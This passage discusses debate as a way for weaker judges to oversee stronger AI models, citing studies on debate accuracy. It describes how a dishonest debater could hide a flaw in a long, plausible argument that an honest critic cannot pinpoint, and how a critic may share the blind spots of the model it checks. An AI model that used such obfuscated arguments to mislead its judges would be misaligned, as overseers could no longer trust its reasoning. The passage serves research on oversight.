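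Debate has worked well when one side can point to evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue about a story the judge could not read. The models could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate.

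Debate's advantage is less clear when there is no hidden text to quote. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including math and logic. Debate did better than advice from a single model that argued for a randomly assigned answer. But debate reliably improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

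This suggests that a critic could help with knowledge extraction where it can reduce a long account to one small point that the reader can settle. For example, a critic with the transcript can immediately expose a quotation that a verbalizer invented. If a written guide to a proof contains a false step, a critic can produce a counterexample that the reader can check with simple arithmetic.

A critic is much less useful when the error has no small point of this kind. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could build a long argument in which every step looks plausible and the flaw could be anywhere. The opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. A judge then has no good way to choose between a detailed argument and a general objection. Machine-only concepts could cause the same difficulty, because a critic who found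 a real fault might be unable to express it in words the judge knows.

The critic may also share the explainer's blind spots, especially if both are copies of the same model. If neither can put the effect of a hint into words, even a long debate may not reveal it to the judge.

A judge may reach the right verdict without learning anything they can use again. A doctor who has followed two models' opposing arguments about a scan may know which diagnosis has better support and still be unable to read the next scan alone. Testing the doctor on new scans without either model would show whether they had learned to read them.
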